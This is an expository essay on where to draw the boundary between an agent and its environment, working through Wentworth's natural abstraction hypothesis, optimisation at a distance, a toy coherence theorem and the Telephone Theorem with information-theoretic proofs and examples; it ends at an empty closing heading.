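# When high-level descriptions of an agent stay the same as its boundary is moved

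## What is the boundary of an agent, and why is it unclear where to draw it?

An agent model divides the world into an agent, which takes in information and acts on it, and an environment, which is everything else. Anyone who uses such a model has to decide where to draw the line between them. In one model of a person driving to work, the agent is the driver's body. The steering wheel is then part of the environment, the actions are pushes on the wheel and pedals, and the observations are the light, sound and pressure that reach the body. In another model, the agent is the body and the car together. The actions are then the grip of the tyres on the road and the flash of an indicator, and the wheel is an internal part, like an elbow.

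Both models fit the same journey, and both seem to give the same coarse description of it, in which somebody is heading for the office, knows about the queue at the bridge and will arrive at about nine. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on a mathematical theory of abstraction, argues that moving an agent's boundary often makes little difference to coarse descriptions like this one. Whether he is right depends on what counts as moving the boundary and what counts as the same description.

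### The line and what crosses it

The line between an agent and its environment is usually called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. In the strict version, which the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2016) gives in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, only sensory information crosses into the agent and only motor outputs cross out. If this were true of our universe, nothing could kill an agent or alter how it thinks, but both can happen. A psychedelic mushroom changes the computations a person thinks with, not just what the person senses, and an agent can kill itself by dropping an anvil on its own head.

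The definition can be made more exact with a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable in a system and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. A Cartesian boundary is a cut that separates the agent's nodes from all the others. Arrows that cross the cut into the agent are observations, and arrows that cross it outward are actions. The graph doesn't show where the cut should go. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth says that no fundamental barrier in the physical world corresponds to the Cartesian boundary. He regards an agent as an abstraction, and the boundary as the edge of that abstraction.

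Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Its working rule, according to the study notes *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, is that the boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, regardless of how much the agent knows about what is outside. A player may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still find it hard to solve, so the cube is outside the boundary. The reward calculation is also outside, even when the agent knows a good deal about it, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

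The rule helps, but it doesn't fix the boundary in one place, since the same notes allow it to be drawn differently for different purposes. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can also shift as an agent comes to control and understand more of its surroundings. (A learner driver watches to see what the car will do; after ten years the car's movements feel like the driver's own.) Software doesn't come with a clear division either. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) gives the example of a simple learning program written as a single series of instructions, where it is not always clear which lines of code are the agent and which are the environment.

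### Three problems with a low-level cut

Wentworth raises three problems for anyone who draws the boundary through the fine physical detail of the world.

The definition counts far too many things as observations or actions. Each time an air molecule hits the driver's hair or skin, an arrow crosses the boundary, so the collision is an observation, an action or both. Hardly anyone would use the words that way. A person notices only a few coarse quantities, such as temperature and pressure, and the definition gives these the same status as every single collision.

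People also change where they draw the line around themselves. Wentworth says that when he drives, he often identifies with the car and not with his body. Someone who loses a limb stops identifying with it. Wentworth has also heard that toilet training upsets small children because they still regard what they are flushing away as part of themselves. These observations about how people think of themselves don't prove that a model with one fixed boundary would predict badly, but they make it hard to believe that everybody means the same physical surface by the edge of an agent. In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agency, allows for a "thick" boundary, a region that counts as inside and outside at once, and the car would be a natural example.

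The remaining problem is that any system, even a rock, can be described as "optimising" its own behaviour. We can draw a boundary around a rock and call everything it does to the ground and the air its actions. If we then assign the value 1 to whatever the rock in fact does and 0 to everything else, the rock achieves the best possible score. Because this works for any system, it adds nothing to our description of the rock.

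Some formal definitions of an agent still allow the agent and its environment to be swapped. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a rule, possibly random, that takes the history of past signals and produces the next action. It defines an environment as a rule that takes the history and produces the next observation. If the set of actions is swapped with the set of observations, every agent becomes an environment and vice versa, so the hillside is as much an agent acting on the rock as the rock is an agent acting on the hillside. The definition covers only the exchange of signals, so this isn't a mistake. But most people use "agent" more narrowly, to mean something that steers some part of the world outside itself. Wentworth's answer to all three problems starts from this narrower meaning, by looking at what an agent exchanges with things far away from it.

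### Information, in bits

To compare two descriptions, we need a measure of how much each one reveals. Information theory provides this measure, and we can introduce most of the terms we need with the example of a traffic light just out of sight around a bend.

The entropy of a variable is the uncertainty about it, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If the light is equally likely to be red or green, its entropy is 1 bit. If it is red nine times in ten, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, since a guess of "red" will usually be right.

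Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable on learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose the light is equally likely to be either colour, and a passenger leans out and reports it but is wrong one time in ten. The report reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits on average, so it carries 0.53 bits of information about the light.

If two passengers look and make mistakes independently, their reports will usually match, so one report helps predict the other. But the reports are conditionally independent given the colour, which means that hearing one doesn't help someone who already knows the colour guess the other.

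In a Markov chain, each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one immediately before it. If the passenger phones the report to a friend who mishears one call in ten, then light → report → what the friend hears is a Markov chain. The friend hears the right colour 82% of the time and gets 0.32 bits of information about the light, compared with 0.53 bits in the passenger's report. Information about the starting variable cannot increase along a Markov chain.

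A cut, or Markov blanket, extends the same idea to a whole system. It is a set of variables that, once known, makes everything on one side statistically independent of everything on the other. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* gives the example of a box that somebody closes and later opens. The inside can affect the outside only through the walls, or through the state of the box when it is closed and when it is opened. Anyone who knew all of that could learn nothing more about the inside by studying the outside.

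Cuts can also be nested. We can draw a shell of air around a hot toaster, then a larger shell around that, and so on out to a thermometer across the kitchen. Each shell is a layer, and the layers form a Markov chain from the toaster outwards. "Far away" means many layers away. The layers can also be moments in time, so this evening's party is far from this morning's preparations even if both happen in the same room.

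The last tool is the sufficient statistic, a function f(Y) of some data that keeps all the information the data hold about a chosen target X:

P(X|Y) = P(X|f(Y))

If you toss a coin ten times to estimate its bias, there are 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails, but only the number of heads matters, and that has just 11 possible values. The order of the tosses would matter if the question were whether the seventh toss came up heads, so a statistic is sufficient only relative to a target. A summary is also relative to a target, because it is the part of a system's state that is informative about something specified outside it.

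### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system. Under this hypothesis, these summaries are roughly the concepts people use, and a wide variety of minds will learn and use approximately the same ones.

Wentworth's example in the AXRP interview is a water bottle. It contains something like a mole of particles, yet six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation, with a few more for the state of the lid. How often real systems can be summarised this briefly, and whether the summaries match human concepts, are empirical questions. Whether different minds converge on the same summaries is more a question for theorems, though these would also need testing. In 2022 Wentworth claimed to have "pretty decent theorems"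 for worlds in which things directly affect only their neighbours. The main one concerns which information survives passing through many layers. He also said that his mathematics did not yet address which agents would converge on the same abstractions. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to look for summaries that stay the same when the boundary moves, but it cannot by itself establish that any given summary does.

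### Three ways to move the line

"Moving the boundary" covers at least three different operations, and an argument that works for one of them may fail for another.

The simplest way to move an agent's boundary is to slide it along a sequence of layers. For a driver watching the traffic ahead, the layers between the traffic and the brain include the windscreen, the surface of the eye, the photoreceptors and the optic nerve. We could say the agent begins at any of these. Sliding the boundary changes which layer we pick, but not the variables, their order or the distant thing of interest, which here is the traffic.

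Redefining goes deeper, because it changes what the layers consist of. A mild version keeps the variables and regroups them: between the toaster and a later temperature reading one can take shells of air, or else snapshots of the whole kitchen at successive moments. A stronger version replaces the variables altogether, and Garrabrant's *Boundaries vs Frames* is about the room this opens up. One way to point at an agent is to take a list of objects, such as atoms, and sort them into agent and environment. Another is to take the set S of all possible states of the world and write it as a product,

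S = A × E

where A holds the possible states of the agent and E those of the environment. Every sorting of the objects yields a product of this kind, but some products come from no sorting. Consider two particles on a line, at positions x₁ and x₂. One can describe them equally well by their midpoint, (x₁ + x₂)/2, and their separation, x₁ − x₂. That is a perfectly good product of two factors, and neither factor belongs to either particle. Garrabrant prefers the more general method because genes, memes and algorithms have no physical outline to trace.

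The third operation is to change the target, the distant thing that the summary is about. Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, described a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everybody inside. Wentworth agreed that layers drawn outward in one direction may give a different abstraction from layers drawn in another. A receiver in one beam can recover the cartoon and a receiver in the other can recover the heart rates, so the summary of the house depends on where the receiver is.

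An everyday change of boundary can mix these operations. Going from "body" to "body and car" is a slide for a question about the traffic ahead, but not for one about the car's engine, because the engine moves from the environment into the agent.

### What counts as the same abstraction

Two summaries are the same abstraction when they carry the same information about the same target, even if they label it differently. A temperature in Celsius and the same temperature in Fahrenheit differ only in their labels, since each determines the other exactly. Rounding to the nearest ten degrees is more than a change of labels, because the original temperature can't be recovered from the rounded one. The air some distance from a toaster is cooler than the toaster, but an observer can correct for the predictable part of the difference, so *The Telephone Theorem* treats that part as a matter of encoding.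 Only the unpredictable part, such as the effect of small air currents, destroys information.

Equal amounts of information are not enough in general. Suppose the target is the suit of a playing card, which has 2 bits of entropy. One witness saw whether the card was red or black. Another saw only whether it belonged to the group "hearts or spades" or the group "diamonds or clubs". Each witness has exactly 1 bit about the suit, and they know different things. Along a Markov chain this cannot happen, because a later layer gets all its information about the source through the earlier one. A lemma in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* states the result for a chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ of variables with finitely many values. The two later variables hold equal amounts of information about M₀ exactly when

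P(M₀|m₁) = P(M₀|m₂)

for every pair of values m₁ and m₂ that can occur together. In other words, an observer who reads one layer and an observer who reads the next arrive at the same odds for every possible state of the source.

For the driver, the windscreen and the eye give the same abstraction of the traffic ahead if a complete reading of either would lead to the same probabilities for events such as the lorry in front braking. Real layers nearly always lose a little information, so the probabilities will be close but seldom identical, and anyone applying the definition has to decide how large a difference to allow.

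## Why might a summary survive a move of the boundary?

Wentworth expects each layer to contain the same summary because many noisy variables lie between an agent and the distant things it interacts with. These variables erase most of the fine detail travelling in either direction, so only a small summary gets through. That summary must pass through every layer on the way, so it should matter little which layer we call the boundary.

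He first made this argument in 2020, to explain how a world without sharp boundaries could contain agents at all. In 2022 he reworked it around the idea that agents steer things that are far away from them, and relied on the Telephone Theorem to claim that the surviving information is nearly the same from one layer to the next.

### What noise erases

Wentworth's *Public Static: What Is Abstraction?* (2020) gives the claim about noise an exact form. Let X be the full state of a system, and let Z be the nearby variables through which it affects everything else. Then f(X) is a good summary if

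P(Y|X) = P(Y|f(X))

for every Y that lies outside both X and Z. This makes f(X) a sufficient statistic whose target is everything far away. An astronomer predicting the sun's path can replace each of the other stars with its total mass, its momentum and the position of its centre of mass, because the movements of plasma inside a star make almost no difference at that range.

Because the definition is restricted to distant variables, we can choose the questions before we look at the summary. Without this restriction the definition would be empty, since we could call any description of a system a good summary for the questions we can answer from it. For example, a list of number plates would be a perfect high-level model of a traffic jam for questions about number plates.

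"Noise" is a loose word for whatever destroys the detail. One reader objected that a person can't see behind a brick wall because the wall is opaque, and that calling the wall noisier than air would be strange. The same reader noted that the equation holds either way. If nothing gets through, f(X) can be a constant.

For an agent A and a distant environment E, each with its own summary, the condition becomes

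P(A, E) = P(f(A), g(E)) · P(A|f(A)) · P(E|g(E))

The two sides depend on each other only through the summaries f(A) and g(E). Once we know these summaries, the remaining detail on one side doesn't help us guess the detail on the other, and we can average out the noisy variables in between.

This still doesn't make the layers interchangeable. Each layer must carry at least the information that arrives at the far end, but it may carry much more. If we extend the telephone chain about the traffic light to ten people, with the same rate of mishearing at every call, the passenger's 0.53 bits shrink to less than 0.01. Moving the boundary along that chain therefore greatly changes how much information about the light crosses it. The argument works only for conserved information, which each layer passes on nearly intact.

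### A laptop and an eye

Wentworth's worked example is a laptop running two lines of Python, which set x to 12 and print 5x + 3. Physically, the run consists of voltages in an enormous number of transistors, and the person at the keyboard sees the number 63. In the coarse model, the laptop's output is whatever in its state matters to the rest of the world, and its input is whatever in the rest of the world matters to it. The engineers who design the compiler, operating system and hardware have to make this model true by ensuring that the machine produces the output the source code specifies and that as little else as possible in its state affects the rest of the world.

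Suppose we draw the laptop's boundary at the processor, the cable to the screen, or the glass of the screen. The physical variables at these places have little in common, but a complete reading at any one of them would be enough to predict that the user will see 63. Wentworth estimates that the exact voltages in the arithmetic circuits affect nothing more than a few microns away, except through the numbers they represent.

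The example depends on who is observing. An engineer who opens the case and puts a probe on the circuit board can read the voltages, which the abstraction leaves out. Wentworth allows for sensitive instruments by adjusting what counts as far away, so a good enough probe is near the transistors however long its cable is. This fits a definition of distance by layers, but we then can't tell from the physical layout which details will be lost.

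An agent's boundary can be moved on the input side, for example from the surface of the eye to the photoreceptors or the optic nerve. Wentworth argues that all three carry mostly similar information about distant things and are therefore likely to give very similar summaries of the environment. He offers this as an illustration, without measurements. It is plausible for the brake lights of a lorry. But the light at the surface of the eye also carries ultraviolet and patterns of polarisation that human photoreceptors barely register. If the summary included everything about the traffic that a layer contains, it would shrink sharply between the eye's surface and the photoreceptors. The argument therefore works only if the summary is limited to what reaches the far end of the chain, which for incoming information is whatever part of the brain chooses the driver's next move. This limit excludes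 the ultraviolet from the summary at every layer, including the eye's surface.

### Actions and observations as summaries

If only the summaries matter at a distance, we can define actions and observations as the contents of those summaries. The agent's actions are then the part of its state that affects distant things, and its observations are the part of the distant environment that affects it. This definition excludes single collisions between air molecules and the driver's hair, because they leave almost no trace far away, but temperature and pressure can still be actions or observations. An interaction's physical size doesn't determine whether it counts. One reader pointed out that a tiny virus can have very large consequences, and Wentworth agreed that physically small interactions can be important.

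Under the new definition, an agent may not know its own observations. In the usual model, an observation is whatever data the agent receives, so the agent has it by definition. In Wentworth's 2020 model, the observation is part of the environment's summary, which reaches the agent through a noisy channel. If the lorry ahead is in fog, for example, the observation is whether its brake lights are on, but the driver sees only a reddish blur.

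The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already worked out how to learn from uncertain evidence like this, as part of a view called radical probabilism. Suppose the blur leaves the driver 80% sure that the lights are on. Suppose also that the driver puts the chance that the lorry is slowing down at 95% if they are on and 10% if they are off. Jeffrey's rule weights the two cases:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78

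The driver ends up 78% sure that the lorry is slowing, without being certain of the observation. The rule assumes that the blur changes only the driver's confidence about the lights, and not the 95% or the 10%.

If we kept the older definition of "input" as the raw data that arrive, the word would have no sharp meaning at the high level. Depending on where we draw the boundary, the raw data could be a pattern of light at the surface of the eye, chemical changes at the photoreceptors or a train of electrical pulses in the optic nerve. These are different variables, and they exist only in the low-level model. The high-level model contains only the environment's summary and the agent's output, so we can't use it to choose among them.

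In 2020 Wentworth thought outputs were different from inputs. An agent's output is itself an object in the high-level model, and a fairly clear test for it is whether the agent assumes it controls that thing when it plans. The test still leaves some freedom, because a driver can count the car's movements as things to choose. By 2022 he treated inputs and outputs alike, and added that we could even stop thinking of the boundary as being at any particular cut.

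One gap concerns planning, because a summary good enough for prediction may fail when somebody interferes with the system. *Public Static* gives the example of a fluid model that divides space into small cells and tracks only the averages in each. The model works for ordinary states of the fluid, but nobody expects it to hold if all the molecules in one cell are pushed into a corner. If actions are summaries, different ways of carrying out the same action must have the same distant effects, which is a stronger requirement than the equation for prediction.

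### The dynamic programming objection

In the 2022 version, the definition of an agent also requires it to optimise something far away from itself. This is meant to exclude the rock, which "optimises" only its own behaviour. The idea came from Adam Shimi, another researcher on theories of agency, and Wentworth at first objected to it.

His objection uses dynamic programming, a method for solving a problem with many steps by working backwards from the last one. Suppose an agent cares about a distant thing X and assigns a utility u(X) to each way it could turn out. We can give every state of the last layer before X the average utility that it leads to, then do the same for the layer before that, and so on back to the agent. The result is a utility over the agent's own actions:

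u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

Here do(A) means that the agent makes the action happen, not just that we learn it happened. An agent that maximises u over the distant X chooses the same actions as one that maximises u′ over its own actions. So every agent that optimises at a distance also optimises its own actions, just as the rock does, and the new condition seems to exclude nothing.

Wentworth's reply is that the converse fails. Every utility over distant things yields one over actions, but many utilities over actions don't come from any utility over distant things. Suppose you can order the food for a party in the morning, at noon or in the evening, and the chances that it arrives on time are 80%, 50% and 20%. If X is only whether there is food at the party, then

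u′(A) = p · u(food) + (1 − p) · u(no food)

where p is the chance of arrival for the order time A. Whatever values we choose for u, noon comes out between the other two. Someone who wants the party to have food should order in the morning, and someone who wants it to fail should order in the evening. A person who always insists on noon may be maximising some utility over order times, but isn't maximising any utility over X, unless food and no food are worth exactly the same.

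This case shows how the condition can exclude something, but it covers one decision and a very narrow target. If X also includes the time printed on the receipt, noon can be the best choice. Wentworth admitted in 2022 that he had answered one objection but had not yet shown that the condition is nontrivial, meaning that some systems optimise at a distance and others don't. He promised to show this in a later post.

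### Bits of optimisation

A follow-up in the same year proved a theorem about optimisation at a distance, though a different one. It measures optimisation by how far a system narrows down what happens. If a marble could be in any of 16 slots and somebody tips the box so that it lands in one of 4, the number of possibilities has halved twice, which makes two bits of optimisation. The general measure compares the distribution P of outcomes with the optimiser at work to a reference distribution Q:

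D(P‖Q) = Σ P(m) log₂ [P(m)/Q(m)]

The theorem is that this quantity can't increase from one layer to the next. Let Pᵢ and Qᵢ be the two distributions at layer Mᵢ. We can expand the difference between the distributions for a pair of neighbouring layers in either order:

D(Pᵢ‖Qᵢ) + D(Mᵢ₊₁ given Mᵢ) = D(Pᵢ₊₁‖Qᵢ₊₁) + D(Mᵢ given Mᵢ₊₁)

The second term on the left is zero, because the two cases differ only in the optimiser and the world outside it works the same way in both. The last term on the right can't be negative, so D(Pᵢ₊₁‖Qᵢ₊₁) ≤ D(Pᵢ‖Qᵢ).

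A reader recognised this as a textbook result related to the second law of thermodynamics, and Wentworth accepted the connection. The same reader found a gap in the assumptions. If influence runs from M₀ to M₂ and only then back to M₁, the step from M₁ to M₂ need not be the same with and without the optimiser. The proof holds if each layer is a cut between everything before it and everything after it. In the reader's example, M₁ is not such a cut.

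The number depends on the reference it is measured against. Another reader imagined a player who sends a video game 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second for an hour, which is 36 million bits. If the reference is random key presses, the player can't bring about any outcome that random presses would have had less than a 1 in 2^36,000,000 chance of producing. But a game normally receives no key presses when nobody is playing. If that is the reference, a single key press can count as infinitely many bits, and the limit rules nothing out.

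The result limits how much an agent can optimise things at a distance, but a rock satisfies that limit as easily as a person does, so the result doesn't supply what was missing. It does make the difference between near and distant optimisation easier to measure. A passenger who drums out a chosen pattern of ten left or right taps has applied ten bits of optimisation to the taps, compared with random tapping, and none to anything at the office where the car is heading. The result also affects what happens when the boundary moves, because we attribute at least as much optimisation to an agent at a near layer as at a distant one. Only the optimisation that persists to the distant layer is independent of where we measure it.

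### A theorem that excludes something

Two years later, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) gave the missing demonstration in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. They consider a system that sees the whole current state at each step and chooses an action. The state and action together determine the next state, and only the final state has any value. They prove that some policies (rules for choosing actions) can't be optimal for any values over final states, except when all final states are worth the same.

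One example is a policy of always staying put, more or less as a rock does, in a world where every state can be reached from every other. If the policy is optimal, the state it stays in must be at least as good as all the others. The policy would stay in any state it started from, so all the states must be equally good.

The general proof works backwards in the same way as the dynamic programming objection. The value of a state S at time t is the best value it can lead to:

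V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1), over the states S′ that can be reached next

Suppose the policy chooses A over B from one starting point and B over A from another. If the policy is optimal, A and B must have the same value, and so must the final states they lead to. If such reversals link all the final states, then all the final states must have the same value. If the reversals leave at least two groups unlinked, we can rank the groups so that the policy is optimal for values that aren't all equal.

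The theorem assumes that nothing before the end has value. If we can also reward earlier steps, we can make any policy optimal by rewarding whatever it does at each one. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) similarly argues that a utility over short-term outcomes can fit the behaviour of a rock, and that only long-range goals impose real constraints. So how far ahead the goals lie does separate some systems from others, at least in this simple setting. The proof doesn't carry over to an agent that sees only part of the current state, as every real agent does.

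Choices that seem inconsistent can become consistent if the final state records how the agent reached it. For example, in a building where the front and side doors both lead to prize rooms A and B, a visitor who chooses A from the front and B from the side is inconsistent if only the room matters. But if the final state includes a record of the door, the visitor can prefer "A by the front" and "B by the side". In the discussion of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Steve Byrnes observed that the theorem excludes nothing if the system always starts in the same place and different paths never lead to the same state. Wentworth agreed that this was "technically correct".

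Byrnes considered it a technicality, because in practice different paths do lead to the same result as far as anyone can measure. A wish never to use one's little finger could in principle be rewritten as an extremely complicated preference about air molecules in 2050, but nobody could act on it in that form. This is a good reply, but it depends on describing the outcome coarsely, since different paths may never lead to the same result at the finest level of physical detail. We therefore need a suitable coarse description of distant things before we can say whether a system optimises at a distance.

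### Cases from the replies

Shimi raised a related worry in 2022. If observations are by definition the contents of the environment's summary, the model seems to assume that the agent already has the right ontology, meaning the right set of concepts for dividing up the world. He suggested that observations might instead be about only some of the summary's contents. This helps with an agent that has missed something, such as a driver who hasn't noticed the queue, but not with one that divides the world up differently. The argument shows which information is available to an agent, but it would take a further argument to show that the agent uses it in that form.

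He also thought the rock was too easy a case. The hard case is a system that behaves clumsily and about which we have little data. It may be a poor optimiser or a capable one biding its time, and an observer can't tell which from knowing that agents optimise distant things.

Bacteria seem to be a counterexample, because they follow chemicals that are in contact with them. Wentworth replied that a bacterium is optimising its own future state, which is far away in time. The same goes for a learning program and a reward it will receive later. But another reader suggested that a rock might be optimising for still being a rock in the future, and distance in time can't exclude that. The two seem to differ in how they respond to changed circumstances, since a bacterium changes course when moved to a different spot, while a chipped rock stays chipped. Wentworth names robustness to changes in the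 environment as another necessary condition, which his 2022 argument doesn't address. He also says he probably isn't interested in an agent that cares only about its immediate surroundings, even as a means to something else, which limits the theory's scope more than it answers the objection.

The hardest case for choosing a boundary is a rock wired to a human, who presses buttons according to the rock's internal state, so that the rock affects distant things. We could draw the boundary around the rock, the human or both, but the reader who proposed the case found none of these satisfactory. Wentworth replied that some boundaries are more natural than others, and that optimisation at a distance is only one of the conditions a natural boundary must meet. He didn't intend his argument to settle which boundary to choose.

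His claim about moving the boundary is correspondingly limited to moves along the layers between an agent and the things it steers. He explicitly excludes moving the boundary to a quite different part of the world, because that may change which agent we are talking about. Going from the human's skin to the surface of the rock looks like one of these excluded moves, even though a wire joins the two.

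## What does the Telephone Theorem prove about conserved information?

Even if the boundary moves only along the layers, we need a reason to think that some information gets through them nearly intact. Wentworth's reason is the 2021 Telephone Theorem. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), he wrote that it had been the main foundation of his mathematics of abstraction for about a year and a half.

The theorem is named after the party game in which each player whispers a message to the next. A player may be unsure whether they heard "dish" or "fish", which is a partial loss. Down a long line, these losses compound until little remains except what nearly every player passed on nearly perfectly, such as the rough length of the message. Wentworth concludes in *The Telephone Theorem* that over many layers information is roughly binary, either conserved almost perfectly or lost, but he and others have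 proved a slightly weaker result.

### The statement

Let M₁ be the source and let M₂, M₃ and so on be the layers around it, so that M₁ → M₂ → M₃ → … is a Markov chain. Wentworth's version starts with two neighbouring layers. They hold exactly the same information about the source only if there are functions fₙ and fₙ₊₁ for which

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1

and which keep everything the two layers hold about M₁. He calls this equation a deterministic constraint. It describes a quantity that anyone can calculate from either layer, always with the same result. The length of the whispered message is one, provided that every player preserves it. In the limit of many layers, Wentworth argues, only constraints of this kind carry information.

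His proof covers the case in which the information stops falling altogether at some layer. In real systems it may go on falling for ever by smaller and smaller amounts. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, gave a formal proof that covers this case too. They showed that for any Markov chain of variables that are discrete or have a probability density, there are functions fₙ such that

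P(M₁|Mₙ) = P(M₁|fₙ(Mₙ)) for every n, and

fₙ(Mₙ) converges in probability to some random variable f∞.

The first line means that fₙ(Mₙ) is a sufficient statistic for the source. The second means that, for any margin, the probability that fₙ(Mₙ) differs from f∞ by more than that margin goes to zero as n grows.

The function they use is simply

fₙ(Mₙ) = P(M₁|Mₙ)

which is the full set of odds that a reader of layer n would give to the possible states of the source. For the traffic light around the bend, it is one number, the probability of red. These odds are sufficient for a simple reason, which Lang spelled out in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. If several different readings of a layer all lead to the same odds, then somebody who learns only that one of those readings occurred will arrive at the same odds as well.

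### The proof

We can split the information that two neighbouring layers jointly hold about the source in either order:

I(M₁;Mₙ) + I(M₁;Mₙ₊₁|Mₙ) = I(M₁;Mₙ₊₁) + I(M₁;Mₙ|Mₙ₊₁)

The second term on the left is zero, because layer n+1 adds nothing about the source for someone who already knows layer n. This leaves

I(M₁;Mₙ) − I(M₁;Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₁;Mₙ|Mₙ₊₁)

The right-hand side can't be negative, so information about the source never increases along the chain. This result is called the data processing inequality. The equation also gives the size of each loss, which is how much more someone who has read only layer n+1 would learn about the source by reading layer n. In the traffic light example, hearing the passenger's own words would give the friend on the phone another 0.21 bits on average, the difference between 0.53 and 0.32.

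A quantity that never rises and can't fall below zero must approach some limit, as long as it is finite to begin with. Once the information is within ε bits of its limit, there are at most ε bits left to lose. So for any two layers n and m beyond that point, with m the further out,

I(M₁;Mₙ|Mₘ) ≤ ε

however many layers lie between them.

It remains to turn this small number of bits into agreement about the odds. The conditional information on the left compares someone who has read both layers with someone who has read only the further one, and averages the difference. The person with both readings can ignore the further one, so

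I(M₁;Mₙ|Mₘ) = E[ D( P(M₁|Mₙ) ‖ P(M₁|Mₘ) ) ]

where D is the same measure of the difference between two distributions that Wentworth uses to count bits of optimisation. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then limits the average gap between the two readers' probabilities for any event to √(ε ln 2 / 2), or about 0.59√ε. If ε is a hundredth of a bit, they differ by at most 6 percentage points on average. As ε shrinks, the odds at all sufficiently late layers draw together, and a sequence that does this has a limit.

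Convergence in probability still allows the odds on a single run of the chain to keep jumping away from the limit, only ever more rarely. In the appendix to *Natural Abstractions*, Chan and colleagues were unsure whether they could exclude this. Lévy's downward theorem, a standard result covered in the probability notes *Lecture 11*, does exclude it, at least for the probability of any particular event. The theorem implies that a forecast made from a shrinking stock of information converges with probability 1. It applies here to the forecast of someone who reads layer n and every layer beyond it. Each step outwards removes one layer from the stock, and the layers beyond n add nothing about the source to what layer n already gives, so this person's forecast is just P(M₁|Mₙ).

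Lévy's theorem also identifies the limit f∞ as the odds that someone could still work out after discarding any finite number of the nearest layers.

### A box of gas

Wentworth's main physical example is a sealed box of gas. The source is the exact initial state of all the molecules, and the layers are snapshots of them at successive moments, so distance from the source is elapsed time. The molecules collide chaotically, and the collisions quickly amplify even quantum uncertainty, so after a while a snapshot doesn't help in working out where each molecule started. But the total energy can be calculated from any snapshot and is always the same, as are the number of molecules and the volume of the box. These are deterministic constraints. Wentworth argues that only they matter for long-term predictions, which is why it is natural to describe a gas by them or, equivalently, by its temperature,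 density and pressure. If someone found another constraint, it might be worth adding to the description.

The theorem didn't select these quantities, though it is encouraging that physicists already use them. Conservation of energy and the claim that collisions and quantum noise destroy the rest both come from physics. If the molecules obeyed Newton's laws exactly and the snapshots were perfect, anyone could calculate the first snapshot from any later one, so the chain would lose nothing. The theorem would still be true, but the conserved summary for a mole of gas would be more than 10²⁴ numbers, giving the position and velocity of every molecule.

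The theorem also holds when no information survives. The web notes *Ergodic Theory of Markov and Related Processes* describe how a chain's correlation with its starting state can decay exponentially, at a rate set by a number called the second eigenvalue. For phone calls in which people mishear one report in ten, that number is 0.8, so the correlation with the traffic light falls by a fifth at every call. The odds of red converge, as the theorem requires, but they approach fifty-fifty whatever colour the light was, so in the limit they carry no information about it.

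### A tree of strings

The equation fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) doesn't have to hold exactly at any layer for information to survive. Wentworth calls this "the big loophole" and illustrates it with string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match the length of an original, throws the original away, then repeats this with each new piece. Every cut adds an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

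No single string stays accurate. A string in the nth layer has picked up n errors, so its noise has variance nσ². But layer n contains 2ⁿ strings, and the average of the 2ⁿ fresh errors at that layer has a variance of only σ²/2ⁿ. The total noise in the average length at layer n is therefore

σ²/2 + σ²/4 + … + σ²/2ⁿ = σ²(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)

which never exceeds σ². A complete reading of a very late layer is about as good as one measurement of the original string with an error of σ. The average is a sufficient statistic here, as the number of heads is for the bias of a coin.

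Suppose that σ is 1 mm and that the lengths of the original strings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 mm. If the noise has variance v mm², the information about the original is ½ log₂(1 + 100/v) bits. The table compares the tree with a single line of copies, in which each string is copied only once.

| Layer | Noise variance, tree average (mm²) | Information, tree (bits) | Noise variance, single line (mm²) | Information, single line (bits) |
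|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.83 | 1 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 3.53 | 2 | 2.84 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 3.33 | 10 | 1.73 |
| 100 | almost exactly 1 | 3.33 | 100 | 0.50 |

The tree loses half a bit, nearly all of it in the first few layers, and keeps the rest forever. Conservation is only "roughly binary" because a partial loss can happen early and stay partial, as long as the later layers pass on nearly everything they receive.

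The averages of two neighbouring layers are almost never exactly equal. The appendix to *Natural Abstractions* notes that the probability that a constraint holds exactly can be zero at every layer while information still gets through. Wentworth knew this, but one of his later summaries omits it and describes the surviving quantities as exactly equal between two parts of a system, which would mislead anyone who knew the theorem only from that summary.

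The string's length survives only if the number of copies keeps growing. If you cut a thousand strings from the original and then copy each once per layer, the average has a noise variance of nσ²/1000 after n layers. The information still disappears, although it takes a thousand times as many layers.

Wentworth asked whether constraints that become exact only in the limit always involve averaging independent noise in this way, and suspected that they do. This is too strong as a claim about every possible chain. Suppose people play telephone with a yes-or-no answer, and the first listener mishears one time in ten, the next one time in a hundred, the next one time in a thousand, and so on. Someone arbitrarily far down the line will still have the right answer 89% of the time, which preserves about half a bit of information without any averaging. But it is hard to think of a physical process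 that would become more accurate at every step, so the suspicion may be right for the systems he had in mind.

### How much this establishes

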